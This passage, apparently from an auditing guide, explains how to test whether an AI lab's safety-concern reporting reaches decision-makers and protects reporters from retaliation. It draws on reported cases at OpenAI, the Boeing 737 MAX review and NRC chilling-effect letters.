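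The company has to keep some replies brief, for example to keep a colleague's disciplinary record private, but it can nearly always tell a reporter whether it understood her concern. The NRC did badly at this. Only nine of the 27 employees believed that it had directly addressed the issue they raised.

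## Testing whether concerns reach decision-makers

Compliance usually has no power to halt a test or delay a launch, so it can log a report correctly, investigate it well and answer the reporter on time without affecting anything. The auditor therefore also has to find out whether the concern reached someone who has that power. Showing that it went to the board is not enough, because it may have been in a 300-page pack that directors received the day after the launch.

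### Five conditions

A concern has reached a decision-maker only if it meets all five conditions in this table.

| Condition | Evidence | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| The right person received it | The document that gives this person or committee the power to stop the activity, and the distribution list | A copy to an adviser who can only recommend |
| It arrived before the decision | The date of receipt and the date of the decision | A paper that members first saw during the vote |
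| Its substance was intact | The original report beside the text that the decision-maker read | "Logging issue, resolved" |
| The decision-maker recorded a response | Minutes or a signed note with a decision and a reason | "The committee noted the update" |
| The reporter received a reply | The message, its date and its agreement with the minutes | A reply that Compliance sent before the committee met |

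A concern fails the test if it misses any one of the conditions. The auditor should record which one, because a paper that arrives late and a bad summary need different fixes.

Job titles are a poor guide to who can act on a concern. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the board's Safety and Security Committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve the company's actions, including by halting a release. An auditor should look for the document that grants this power and any occasion when the committee used it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that outside evaluators' serious findings could go to that committee or, at Anthropic, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Before counting either body as a decision-maker, the auditor should check whether it can stop a release itself or only pressure the people who can.

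The date of the formal vote can also be misleading. By then the company may have signed contracts or briefed customers, which can make a warning much harder to act on. The auditor should find the last day on which the company could have changed course without breaking a commitment and, if that day came before the vote, use it as the deadline.

A committee that hears a concern and accepts the risk has responded if the minutes name the risk and give a reason. A request for more information counts only once the committee has received the answer. *Embedded Assessments* recommends that developers publish which of the evaluators' recommendations they intend to adopt, with a plan for doing so. A committee could keep the same kind of record for staff concerns without publishing it.

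The reply belongs on the list because the reporter may be the only person who can tell that the committee answered the wrong question. If the engineer hears that the committee was satisfied with the recorder's repair, she can write back that she was asking about the two weeks before it.

### Tracing a report forward

Forward tracing follows the original report through the case system and the committee papers to the minutes. The auditor might find this trail for the engineer's report.

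| Date | Record | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Vendor's copy of the report | "The recorder captured nothing for two weeks. We cannot say what the model did." |
| March 4 | Case system | The same text, classed as a safety concern |
| March 20 | Investigation memo | Confirms the gap and recommends repeating the tests |
| March 27 | Draft committee paper | "Two weeks of test records missing, repeat recommended" |
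| March 30 | Final committee paper | "Logging issue, resolved" |
| April 2 | Minutes | The committee noted the update and approved the release |

The concern was still recognisable on March 27, but somebody cut it within three days. The paper's version history should identify the editor, who may have had an innocent reason, such as a limit of one line per item. Without the draft, the auditor would know only that the substance of the concern was lost somewhere between the investigators and the committee. She should ask for drafts early, before the company deletes them.

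Concerns are easier to trace if the committee papers include case numbers. Without them, the auditor has to match items by subject and date, and can easily confuse two concerns about the same model.

Some concerns reach decision-makers in conversation. If a director says the chief executive mentioned a reported concern by phone, the auditor can ask the director, without prompting, to describe what happened. An answer that matches the original report is some evidence that the director was told the substance of the concern. But if nobody made a note of the call, the concern still has no recorded response.

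A trail that ends early isn't always a defect, since many concerns need no senior attention. Re-performing triage should already show whether staff were right to stop the concern there.

### Tracing a decision backward

Forward tracing can follow only reported concerns. Backward tracing starts from a decision, such as a launch or the closing of an incident, and looks for the concerns that should have informed it. The auditor searches the case log, incident files, test notes and team messages for anything staff had raised by that date. She also asks a few people who worked on the launch or incident what had worried them at the time. Then she compares the results with the papers the decision-makers saw.

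The auditor should build her list of decisions from sources outside the board papers, such as public release notes, contracts with partners and closed incident files, because board papers will not mention a decision that nobody told the directors about. For example, former OpenAI director Shivon Zilis testified in 2026 that the board was alarmed when the company released ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

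In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India in a new version of its Bing search engine. OpenAI had not yet released the model, and its safety board had not approved it. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, members of Congress Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote that Microsoft at first denied the test, then acknowledged it after a former OpenAI employee's whistleblowing report and press scrutiny.

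Rosie Campbell, a former member of OpenAI's AGI readiness team, also described the missing review when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). She didn't think the model had posed a huge risk. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports her concern that the company needed to set strong precedents as its technology became more powerful.

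There is less evidence about how the board found out. TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025) summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, in which nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting and a director heard about it in a hallway conversation. The digest does not identify the other person, who may have been an employee raising a concern or someone mentioning the test in passing. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, another summary of the excerpt, also reports that Altman had not told the board. According to California Insider, Altman testified in 2026 that he "was not trying to deceive the board", though he was speaking about his dealings with the directors in general.

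By this account, the information reached a director, but late and by luck. An auditor tracing concerns forward in 2022 would have found nothing, because OpenAI had not yet opened its hotline. An auditor working backward would have started from the Bing deployment, asked for the safety board's approval, and found that OpenAI did not have it.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. According to TBPN Digest, board member Helen Toner asked for the documents and found that the committee had approved only one. An auditor should likewise ask to see each approval rather than accept a statement that it exists.

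The same applies to legal clearance. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, which draws on Hagey's book, describes a Slack screenshot of a similar claim and a lawyer who denied having said it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #12* harshly criticizes Altman but calls skipping the review in that case "not crazy". Even so, Murati was relying on legal advice that the lawyer said he never gave, and an auditor could have settled the matter by messaging him.

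KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with OpenAI and Altman, who had argued that he sued too late. The verdict therefore probably doesn't settle which witnesses were right about these events.

Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI to list every occasion when a product had bypassed safety protocols. They also asked who could veto a release and when others could overrule a veto. An internal auditor can ask the same questions and check the answers against her own list of launches.

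Hindsight is the main weakness of backward tracing. After an incident, people remember worries they never voiced, so the auditor should count a concern only if she finds a dated message or two people independently describe the same conversation. She should also choose decisions at random and include launches that went well. If she looks only at launches that went badly, she will find ignored warnings but won't know whether the company ignored just as many before launches that went well.

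### Comparing the three sets of records

Tracing a single concern in full can take hours, so it helps to compare lists first. The auditor already matched the vendor's log to the case system when she tested logging. She now adds to that comparison every item in the year's board packs that mentions a staff concern, and looks into the entries that don't match. Her export from the case system should include closed and deleted cases.

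- In the vendor's log but not the case system: the company lost the report at intake, unless it was spam, a duplicate or a marked test report.
- In the case system but not the vendor's log: the concern probably came by email or in person. A year with no such cases suggests that nobody logs them.
- In the case system but not the board pack: triage staff may have been right to stop it, and the file should contain their reason.
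- In the board pack but not the case system: directors heard about it another way, and the auditor should ask why the reporter avoided the channel.

Comparing totals can miss lost reports. Even if the vendor received 20 reports and the case system contains 20 cases, three of the vendor's reports may have gone missing while three others came in by email.

Some differences have harmless causes. A report that arrives on December 30 may not enter the case system until January 4, in the next quarter. Compliance may also merge reports, so that five testers who describe the same weakness produce one case. Merging them is sensible, but the board paper should still state that five people reported the weakness.

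### A worked example

Suppose a lab's staff reported 24 safety concerns last year through the hotline, the compliance mailbox and letters. The auditor traces all of them.

| Stage | Concerns remaining | What happened to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 24 | |
| Entered the case system | 21 | The company lost 3 at intake |
| Needed senior attention | 15 | 6 did not need it |
| Appear in board papers | 11 | 4 went no further, though they should have |
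| Kept their substance | 7 | 4 became too vague to act on |

Of the 15 concerns in the case system that needed senior attention, 7 (47%) reached the board in a usable form. The auditor also checked the executive committees' papers to see whether any committee had dealt with the missing four, and found no evidence that one had.

She then reads the three reports that the company lost at intake. If all three also needed senior attention, the rate is 7 of 18, or 39%. An auditor who starts from the case system would get 7 of 15, or 47%, because the lost reports are missing from the total.

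An audit that starts from the board papers produces an even better result, because 7 of the 11 concerns there (64%) are intact. A manager who counts any appearance in the papers as a success could claim 11 of 15 (73%). Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI how many hotline reports had gone to its board. At this lab the answer would be 11, and no one could tell from that number that four of the 11 were too vague to act on.

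Even 39% overstates how well the channel works, because it leaves out timing, responses and replies. If two of the seven concerns that arrived intact came after the launch they were about, only 5 of 18 (28%) arrived intact and in time.

The total of 24 is also too low if some staff took their concerns elsewhere, and backward tracing gives a rough idea of how many did. If the auditor traces several launches backward and finds 10 concerns, 8 of which are among the 24, her original list seems to capture about 80% of concerns, which suggests a total of 24 / 0.8, or 30. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. It assumes that a concern's presence on one list doesn't affect its chance of being on the other. Frightened employees' concerns would probably be missing from both lists, so the real total is likely to be higher.

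### What the Boeing panel found

Boeing's formal channel held only a small part of what staff had reported. After two fatal 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an expert review of how the company managed safety. The experts read more than 4,000 pages of documents and held over 250 interviews. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, published their findings in February 2024 as *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

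Boeing set up a reporting programme called Speak Up in 2019 and described it as a preferred way to report. Employees told the panel that they distrusted its anonymity, were unsure which of the company's several reporting systems to use, and preferred to tell their managers. The panel could not verify that Boeing systematically captured and resolved the concerns raised with managers, and it found that these concerns did not consistently enter the safety management system. An auditor who started from the Speak Up log would have missed most of what staff had reported.

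The panel found problems with several of the five conditions. Reporters did not consistently learn the outcome. Managers could investigate reports from within their own reporting chain. Pilots' input did not go directly or consistently to the highest-level decision-making groups that had no pilot as a member. Some interviewees thought that whether pilots were heard depended on who the executives were at the time.

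Boeing promoted three behaviours, "Seek, Speak & Listen", but the panel saw little or no attention to seeking and listening. An AI lab's auditor can test for the same fault by checking whether the agenda for each model's launch meeting includes the open concerns about that model. If the agendas never include them, the committee hears only the concerns that someone manages to raise with it.

The panel wanted Boeing to document and track safety concerns that staff raise informally with managers. It also recommended a process that would give flight and test crews who raise concerns a formal acknowledgement and a timely response from the appropriate level of management. Boeing would have to give the FAA the resolution and "the entire communication chain" on request. This access would let the FAA do a forward trace at any time, and a lab could give its audit committee the same right.

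The review panel that examined Boeing relied on interviews, surveys and documents, and did not publish records tracing individual reports. By "could not verify", it meant that it lacked evidence of a working process, not that it had proof concerns got lost. It accepted that telling a manager may be effective, but Boeing could not show that it was. An AI lab that relies on its managers would have the same difficulty. In September 2024, the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations and was tracking their completion, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

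### How summaries lose content

Directors can't read every file, so somebody has to summarise. Each person who shortens a text removes details that seem minor to them, and the model's name and the date of the decision that the concern affects are often among the first to go. Uncertainty also tends to get lost, so that "we don't know whether anything happened" becomes "no evidence of harm". Writers also add reassurance, because directors are likely to ask questions about a paper that describes an unsolved problem.

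The auditor can score how much information a summary loses from the original report. Before reading the summary, she breaks the report into six elements. She then gives each element 2 points if the summary keeps it, 1 if it weakens it and 0 if it omits it or gets it wrong. The short summary in the table is "Logging issue, resolved". The longer one is 30 words: "The recorder captured nothing during two weeks of tests on the new model, so nobody can say what it did. The reporter wants the tests repeated before the committee votes."

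| Element | Original report | Short version | 30-word version |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The recorder captured nothing for two weeks | 1 | 2 |
| Which system | The new model, in internal tests | 0 | 2 |
| Why it matters | Nobody can say what the model did | 0 | 2 |
| How certain it is | The gap is certain, and she has seen no sign of harm | 0 | 1 |
| Which decision it affects | The vote on the release | 0 | 2 |
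| What the reporter wants | New tests before the vote | 0 | 2 |
| Total out of 12 | | 1 | 11 |

A summary should pass only if it scores at least 9 in total and has no zero for what happened, why it matters or which decision it affects. Without the second condition, a summary that left out only why the problem matters would pass with a score of 10, and a busy director would skip it. The threshold of 9 is a judgement, and the auditor should agree it with the board before scoring any summaries.

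Two people, at least one with technical knowledge, should score each summary separately. As a cross-check, auditors can show the summary to a specialist who hasn't seen the report and ask what has gone wrong and what the committee ought to decide. If the specialist reads "Logging issue, resolved" and sees nothing to decide, the committee probably didn't either.

A summary may have to leave out a detail that would identify the reporter, and the scorer should give full marks if a more general phrase makes the same point. If investigators found that the concern was mistaken, for instance because a backup copy of the records existed, the summary keeps the concern's substance as long as directors can see what the concern was and why it was wrong.

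The auditor can also score each document in the trail. If the investigation memo scores 11 and the committee paper scores 1, the company needs to change how it writes committee papers, not retrain its investigators.

### Why quarterly reports are too slow

California requires large developers to share reports with their directors at least once a quarter. The Institute for Law & AI values these reports as a check on the channel itself. They suit that purpose but are too infrequent to warn directors promptly. If directors receive one report on March 31 and the next on June 30, they will not hear about a concern raised on April 1 for 90 days.

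Most boards stop accepting papers some time before they meet. If a board meets quarterly and its deadline is two weeks before each meeting, a concern that arrives the day after the deadline won't reach the board for about 15 weeks. The law may allow an even longer gap. If "quarter" means a calendar quarter, a company could share reports on January 1 and then on June 30, almost six months apart.

The next table gives the chance that directors hear about a concern before a launch, assuming the board meets every 91 days and the concern arrives on a random day. If the board papers close on the day of the meeting, the chance is the number of days between the concern and the launch divided by 91. If the papers close two weeks before the meeting, the auditor subtracts 14 from the number of days before dividing.

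| Days from the report to the launch | Papers close on the day of the meeting | Papers close two weeks before |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 15% | 0% |
| 21 | 23% | 8% |
| 30 | 33% | 18% |
| 60 | 66% | 51% |

A concern about a launch three weeks away will probably miss the directors, even at a company that meets every legal deadline. The company needs an urgent route as well, with these features:

- A written trigger based on the decision at stake, such as any credible concern about a launch or test due before the next board report
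- A compliance officer who can use the route without an executive's permission
- A named director and a deputy, with phone numbers that work at weekends
- A time limit in hours, for example 24
- The reporter's own words, with identifying details removed
- A rule that the launch committee must record an answer before it approves the launch

An employee who files a report the night before a launch cannot veto the launch. The rule only requires the committee to answer, which it can do in an hour if the concern is weak. Too many alarms are a more serious problem than last-minute delays, because a director who gets a call every week will stop treating the calls as urgent.

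The auditor can check the trigger for contacting a director at home by applying it to last year's reports. In the worked example, the trigger is too broad if it would have sent the director 16 of the 18 important concerns, and too narrow if it would have sent none, since two arrived shortly before a launch. She should also call the director and the deputy on a Sunday with a test message, and time how long it takes to get an answer from someone who knows what they are allowed to do.

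### When the report is about an executive

An urgent route that runs through the chief executive's office does not work for a report about the chief executive. For each senior role, including general counsel, head of compliance and chair of the board, the auditor should ask who would see a report that named its holder. Companies often name an alternate recipient for reports about the usual one, but not for reports about the alternate. Anthropic's policy sent reports about its Responsible Scaling Officer to the president, at least in an earlier version, so an auditor there would ask where a report about the president goes.

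Even if the written rule is sound, the software may not follow it. The case system may automatically email every new report to the general counsel, or an executive's assistant may have access that nobody remembers granting. To check, the auditor can submit a marked test report about an executive who has agreed to take part, then read the system's access log.

Board papers need the same check. A chief executive who reviews the draft papers before directors see them can remove or soften an item about himself. Compliance should send such reports straight to the chair of the audit committee, and the auditor should confirm that no one accused in a report can edit the committee's agenda. The minutes should show that an accused director left the room.

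The events at OpenAI in 2023 show what can happen when senior people lack a route they trust. According to Al-Sibai, Murati told Toner that Altman had insisted on bringing a human resources representative to his one-to-one meetings with Murati until she promised not to share certain information with the board. Murati and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, later sent directors files of evidence by self-destructing email. The concerns reached the board, which dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned days later.

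Self-deleting messages protect the sender but leave a board with little evidence to show anyone who questions its decision. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI's directors stayed silent about their reasons largely to protect Murati. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reports that a review by the law firm WilmerHale found the board had acted abruptly and had not given Altman a chance to respond. The review attributed Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust between him and the board.

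An independent investigator could have helped with both problems by collecting the documents and hearing the accused executive's side. The board could then have cited the findings without revealing who first raised the concern. The audit committee should be able to hire an investigator without asking management for the money. The auditor can test this by checking whether the committee controls its own budget and has already chosen a firm that does no other work for the company.

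## Testing for retaliation and fear

Someone who reports a concern can get a prompt and honest reply and still lose her projects six months later. Few managers write down that they are punishing someone for speaking up, and some don't admit it to themselves. The records show a lower rating, a reorganisation or a dismissal, with some other reason given, and the auditor has to judge whether that reason is the real one. OpenAI and several of its former staff have disagreed publicly on this question since 2024.

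### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the team responsible for keeping future AI systems under control. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company accused him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, of leaking, and that it was unclear what either had leaked. Silicon UK adds that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

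Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI #8*. He said he wrote a memo in 2023 criticising OpenAI's security, later sent it to board members, and got a warning from human resources for doing so. By his account, the alleged leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing the sensitive parts. He said the company told him it had fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the memo. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

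Aschenbrenner admits that he sent a document outside the company, so the dispute is mostly about the penalty. An internal auditor could look up what happened to other people who sent drafts to outsiders for comment.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing staff from ever criticising the company and from mentioning that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned). AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* dates the practice to 2017.

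Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement when he left in April 2024. He put the equity at stake at about 85% of his family's net worth, and press estimates ranged from $1.7 million to $2 million. Vox published an investigation on May 17, and the next day Sam Altman said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the cancellation clause, but Vox reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and promised to release former staff from theirs unless the obligation was mutual.

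OpenAI says it never cancelled any vested shares. If so, the threat worked without the company carrying it out. A LessWrong post that AIWI cites suggests more than 500 people may have signed, and only five have publicly confirmed their release. Most of the others may also be free to speak, but outsiders can't tell.

Anthropic had similar terms in its severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June 1 and would not enforce the old ones.

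That month, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that the company's agreements broke federal whistleblower law. According to the Washington Post, they alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected staff who made protected disclosures. Five senators wrote to Altman about the agreements. AIWI found no public record of any SEC action, but the SEC often closes inquiries without announcing them, so the outcome of the complaint is unknown.

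### The safety executive dismissed in January 2026

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026 after she opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI also denied that her departure was related to issues she had raised.

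The executive's alleged offence is unrelated to the concern she raised, so an auditor would need to check both whether the discrimination finding was sound and whether OpenAI treated her as it treats other managers with similar findings. If a colleague complained about her in good faith, he is also a reporter and needs protection.

### The three researchers dismissed in autumn 2026

In the latest case, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1, 2026. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR. OpenAI has not published its specific reasons for the dismissals.

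The former employees gave their account in posts on X and in Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety bodies that they published on October 8. OpenAI gave its side in public statements and an internal memo, which NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes.

| Point | What OpenAI says | What the three say |
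|---|---|---|
| Reason | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | The reasons are a pretext, and the company punished them for speaking out on safety or working with outsiders |
| Basis | A "thorough investigation" | Korbak got no details and nothing in writing |
| Work with METR | The mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator | OpenAI told Korbak the problem was how he communicated with METR, which was his job |
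| Other outside contacts | Nothing specific | OpenAI told Balesni he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He says he shared no company secrets and that board members and executives knew of his work |
| An executive's email | Nothing specific | Wang had access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes |
| Effect on colleagues | The company does not dismiss people for raising concerns | Former colleagues are afraid to speak |

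OpenAI's statements on METR are hard to reconcile. Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to the researchers' communication with METR, while the statement NPR received implies that some of the mishandling did involve an outside evaluator. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as citing a thorough investigation, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports its denial that the dismissals concerned "speaking out". Neither article includes evidence that would let an outsider check these claims. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the dismissed researchers, have published more detail, but they are the only source for most of it, and they have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissals.

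Advocates have been less cautious. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. Koch, who founded AIWI, wrote the commentary with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, and its argument depends on the researchers' account being right. Twenty House Democrats have also asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

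In their letter, the three researchers do not describe using the Integrity Line. They raised safety questions in their ordinary work, as OpenAI prefers staff to do. An auditor who checked only what happened to hotline users would miss all three. She should also check what happened to people who challenged a launch in a meeting, helped an investigation or worked with outside evaluators, as far as she can identify them from minutes and case files.

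### Reading the contracts

Contracts are the easiest place to look for deterrents to speaking up because the auditor doesn't have to rely on anyone's memory. She should collect every template the company has used since it was founded, including those for contractors, severance and legal settlements, and check them for terms that could discourage people from raising concerns.

| Term | How it deters reporting | What to check |
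|---|---|---|
| A ban on criticising the company | Former staff cannot warn the public | Whether the contract makes a plain exception for safety concerns |
| Secrecy about the agreement itself | Staff cannot compare terms or get them challenged | Whether anyone may show the agreement to a lawyer, a regulator or the press |
| Consent or notice before contacting an authority | The company learns who is reporting | Whether any template, old or new, contains such a term |
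| Waiver of whistleblower awards | Reporting costs a career and earns nothing | Whether the waiver excludes government awards |
| Power over vested shares | A former employee can lose most of her savings | Cancellations, and exclusions from share sales |

The last row needs two checks because shares in a private company are hard to sell. A company that can bar a former employee from the occasional sales it organises can make her shares nearly worthless without cancelling any.

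The auditor should read signed agreements as well as the templates, because senior people often negotiate their own terms. She should read the agreements of everyone who left a safety team and a random sample of the rest. Where the company has promised to release people, she can compare the list of signatories with the list of release letters and count the people who have no letter. If the company claims it has never cancelled vested shares, she can search the share register for reductions after a departure date.

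A whistleblowing exception in a contract doesn't help someone who thinks she signed away her right to speak. AIWI reports that in the Future of Life Institute's January 2026 index, only Anthropic got full marks for stating explicitly that such contracts cannot prevent whistleblowing on safety. OpenAI and Google got 7 out of 10, and five companies got zero. An auditor can ask ten people who recently left what they believe they are allowed to say and compare their answers with what they signed.

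### Comparing reporters with their colleagues

Retaliation can happen without a dismissal, so an auditor who counts only dismissals would miss such cases. According to the Future of Life Institute, William Huesman, a former Google Cloud director, alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that his supervisor marginalised and "ultimately blacklisted" him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct. He said this led him to resign. Google had not responded to a request for comment, and as far as the institute records, his claims have not been tested in court.

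For each person who reported under her own name, the auditor picks perhaps three colleagues with the same job, seniority and length of service, and similar ratings before the report. The auditor then compares the two groups before and after the reports.

- Pay rises, bonuses and new share grants
- Performance ratings, including who wrote them
- Projects, and at an AI lab also computing budget and access to the newest models
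- Promotions, transfers and departures of every kind

Auditors can easily overlook the loss of a computing budget, which leaves a researcher unable to do her job even if she keeps her title and salary. They should also count resignations as departures, because the company and the employee may disagree about whether she resigned or was fired. When the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020, the company said it had accepted her resignation and she said it had fired her.

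The auditor shouldn't give human resources a list of reporters. If there are 12 reporters and three matched colleagues for each, she can request data on all 48 people and separate the two groups herself.

Suppose 4 of the 12 left within a year of reporting, and 12% of comparable staff leave in a normal year. The auditor would expect one or two departures (12 × 0.12 = 1.44). If each person independently has a 12% chance of leaving, the chance that exactly k of them leave is C(12, k) × 0.12^k × 0.88^(12−k), where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 12.

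| Reporters who leave | Chance if reporting makes no difference |
|---|---|
| 0 | 22% |
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 4 or more | 5% |

A result this unusual justifies looking further, since the inquiry takes a few days and the alternative is to ignore a possible pattern of retaliation. But it doesn't prove retaliation, because the 5% is the chance of seeing so many departures if reporting makes no difference, not the chance that the company is innocent.

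The departures may have causes other than retaliation. People who report a problem may already be unhappy, or may leave because they think the company is unsafe, which would be a serious finding but not evidence of retaliation. Three of the four may have worked on a team that the company closed. The assumed normal rate may also be too low. If 20% of safety researchers leave each year because other labs keep hiring them, the chance of four or more departures rises to about 21%, and the result is unremarkable. The auditor should choose the comparison group before she sees the numbers, or she will be tempted to pick the one that gives the answer she expects.

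She also shouldn't be reassured by a clean result. If retaliation doubled the departure rate to 24%, four or more of the 12 would leave only about 32% of the time, so the test would miss a problem of that size in two years out of three.

The inquiry has to go person by person. Auditors need to find out whether the manager who set the rating or approved the exit knew about the employee's report, since retaliation is unlikely if he didn't. They also need to compare the rating with the previous year's. An outside interviewer should probably ask the former employee for her account some months after she has left, when she depends less on the company's goodwill.

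None of this works for anonymous reporters. The auditor can't look up their ratings because she doesn't know who they are, and trying to identify them would break the promise of anonymity. Since more than half of reports at a typical organisation are anonymous, a comparison of named reporters may cover less than half of all reporters. She can ask through the anonymous mailbox whether anything has changed at work, but most anonymous reporters never log back in. She also can't track what happens to an employee whom a manager wrongly suspects of writing an anonymous report.

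### How the nuclear regulator looks for fear

Fear is a problem for a safety system even if no one has retaliated, because people who expect punishment will stay silent even if that expectation is wrong. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, therefore assesses fear directly. It expects nuclear plants to maintain a "safety conscious work environment", in which workers feel free to raise concerns with their managers and the NRC without fear of retaliation.

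NRC inspectors check for retaliation and fear when they review how a nuclear plant finds and fixes its problems. They interview workers, alone or in groups, about whether they would hesitate to raise a concern, whether they know of anyone who suffered for raising one, and which routes they trust. They also examine the plant's employee concerns programme, the route for workers who don't want to go to their managers, to see how it handled its cases and whether workers know and trust it. If the evidence points to a problem, the NRC can carry out a more focused inspection.

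When the NRC concludes that workers may be afraid to speak up, it can send the plant's owner a chilling effect letter. In the letter, the agency sets out its concern and asks the owner to explain what it will do. The NRC doesn't first have to prove that a manager punished anyone. The letter isn't a fine, but it is normally public, which gives the owner a strong reason to act.

In March 2016 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) a letter about a chilled work environment in the operations department of its Watts Bar plant in Tennessee. The NRC had concluded that operators feared retaliation if they used at least some of the available routes for raising safety concerns. There were also signs that people outside the control room had undue influence over operators' decisions.

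A 2009 order, issued after a retaliation case at another of its plants, already required TVA to review proposed disciplinary action for retaliation and for its effect on other workers' willingness to speak. In 2017 the NRC issued a second order, partly because TVA had not fully complied with the first. A lab that adopts such a review shouldn't assume that managers will use it.

The Watts Bar finding concerned a single department. A lab-wide average could hide a similar problem in one team, so an auditor should interview by team and ask about specific events, for example "When did someone last object to a launch date, and what happened to them?" If a team of 15 says nobody ever has, the auditor should follow up.

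Internal auditors are at a disadvantage to inspectors because they work for the employer the interviewee fears. An outside firm can hold the interviews and report only themes, and it should repeat the interviews after any dismissal that staff are talking about. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that their former colleagues are now afraid, and OpenAI says it doesn't punish people for raising concerns. Both could be true, because a rumour can cause as much fear as a real reprisal. OpenAI could find out how its safety staff feel with a few weeks of interviews, but interviews alone won't show whether any fear comes from rumour or reprisal.

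### Punishing a leak or punishing a concern

AI labs have good reasons to punish leaks. A stolen training method can be very valuable to a competitor, and details of a model's weaknesses can help an attacker. An employee who raises a concern can still be dismissed for sending trade secrets to a rival.

The same act can both raise a concern and break a confidentiality rule. A researcher usually has to describe a safeguard to explain why it is weak, and the people who most need to hear the explanation may include an outside evaluator or a director who isn't normally entitled to the details. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google often framed its dismissals of employees who had raised ethical or scientific objections as security or academic disputes. That framing could have been a cover story, or the employees could really have broken the rules while objecting, and the recorded reason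 for dismissal won't show which.

People may also leak a concern after raising it elsewhere without success. In the six cases of named whistleblowers that AIWI published, people had tried internal routes first. AIWI chose those cases from more than 70, so they may not be typical, but auditors can still ask in every leak investigation whether the person had already raised the matter internally and what happened.

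Leak investigations can also frighten people who have leaked nothing. AIWI reports that in February 2026 OpenAI's security team had a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to work out who had seen information that appeared in the press. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm them. Any lab with such a tool should block its use on speak-up reports, and the auditor should check this by reading the tool's query log.

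An auditor reviewing the dismissal of someone who had raised a concern should build a timeline before reading the company's reasons. The timeline needs the dates on which the person raised the concern, each decision-maker learned of it, the investigation opened and the company dismissed the person.

- What led the company to look at this person? If a manager asked for a search of her emails the week after she objected to a launch, a real breach found that way is still suspect, because a search of almost anyone's emails might turn one up.
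- Did a written rule forbid the conduct at the time? Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that OpenAI was still developing its policies on outside investigators while the Hugging Face investigation was under way.
- Who received the information, and had the company authorised that person to have it?
- What did the company do to others who did the same thing?
- Did the employee receive the reason in writing and a chance to answer it?

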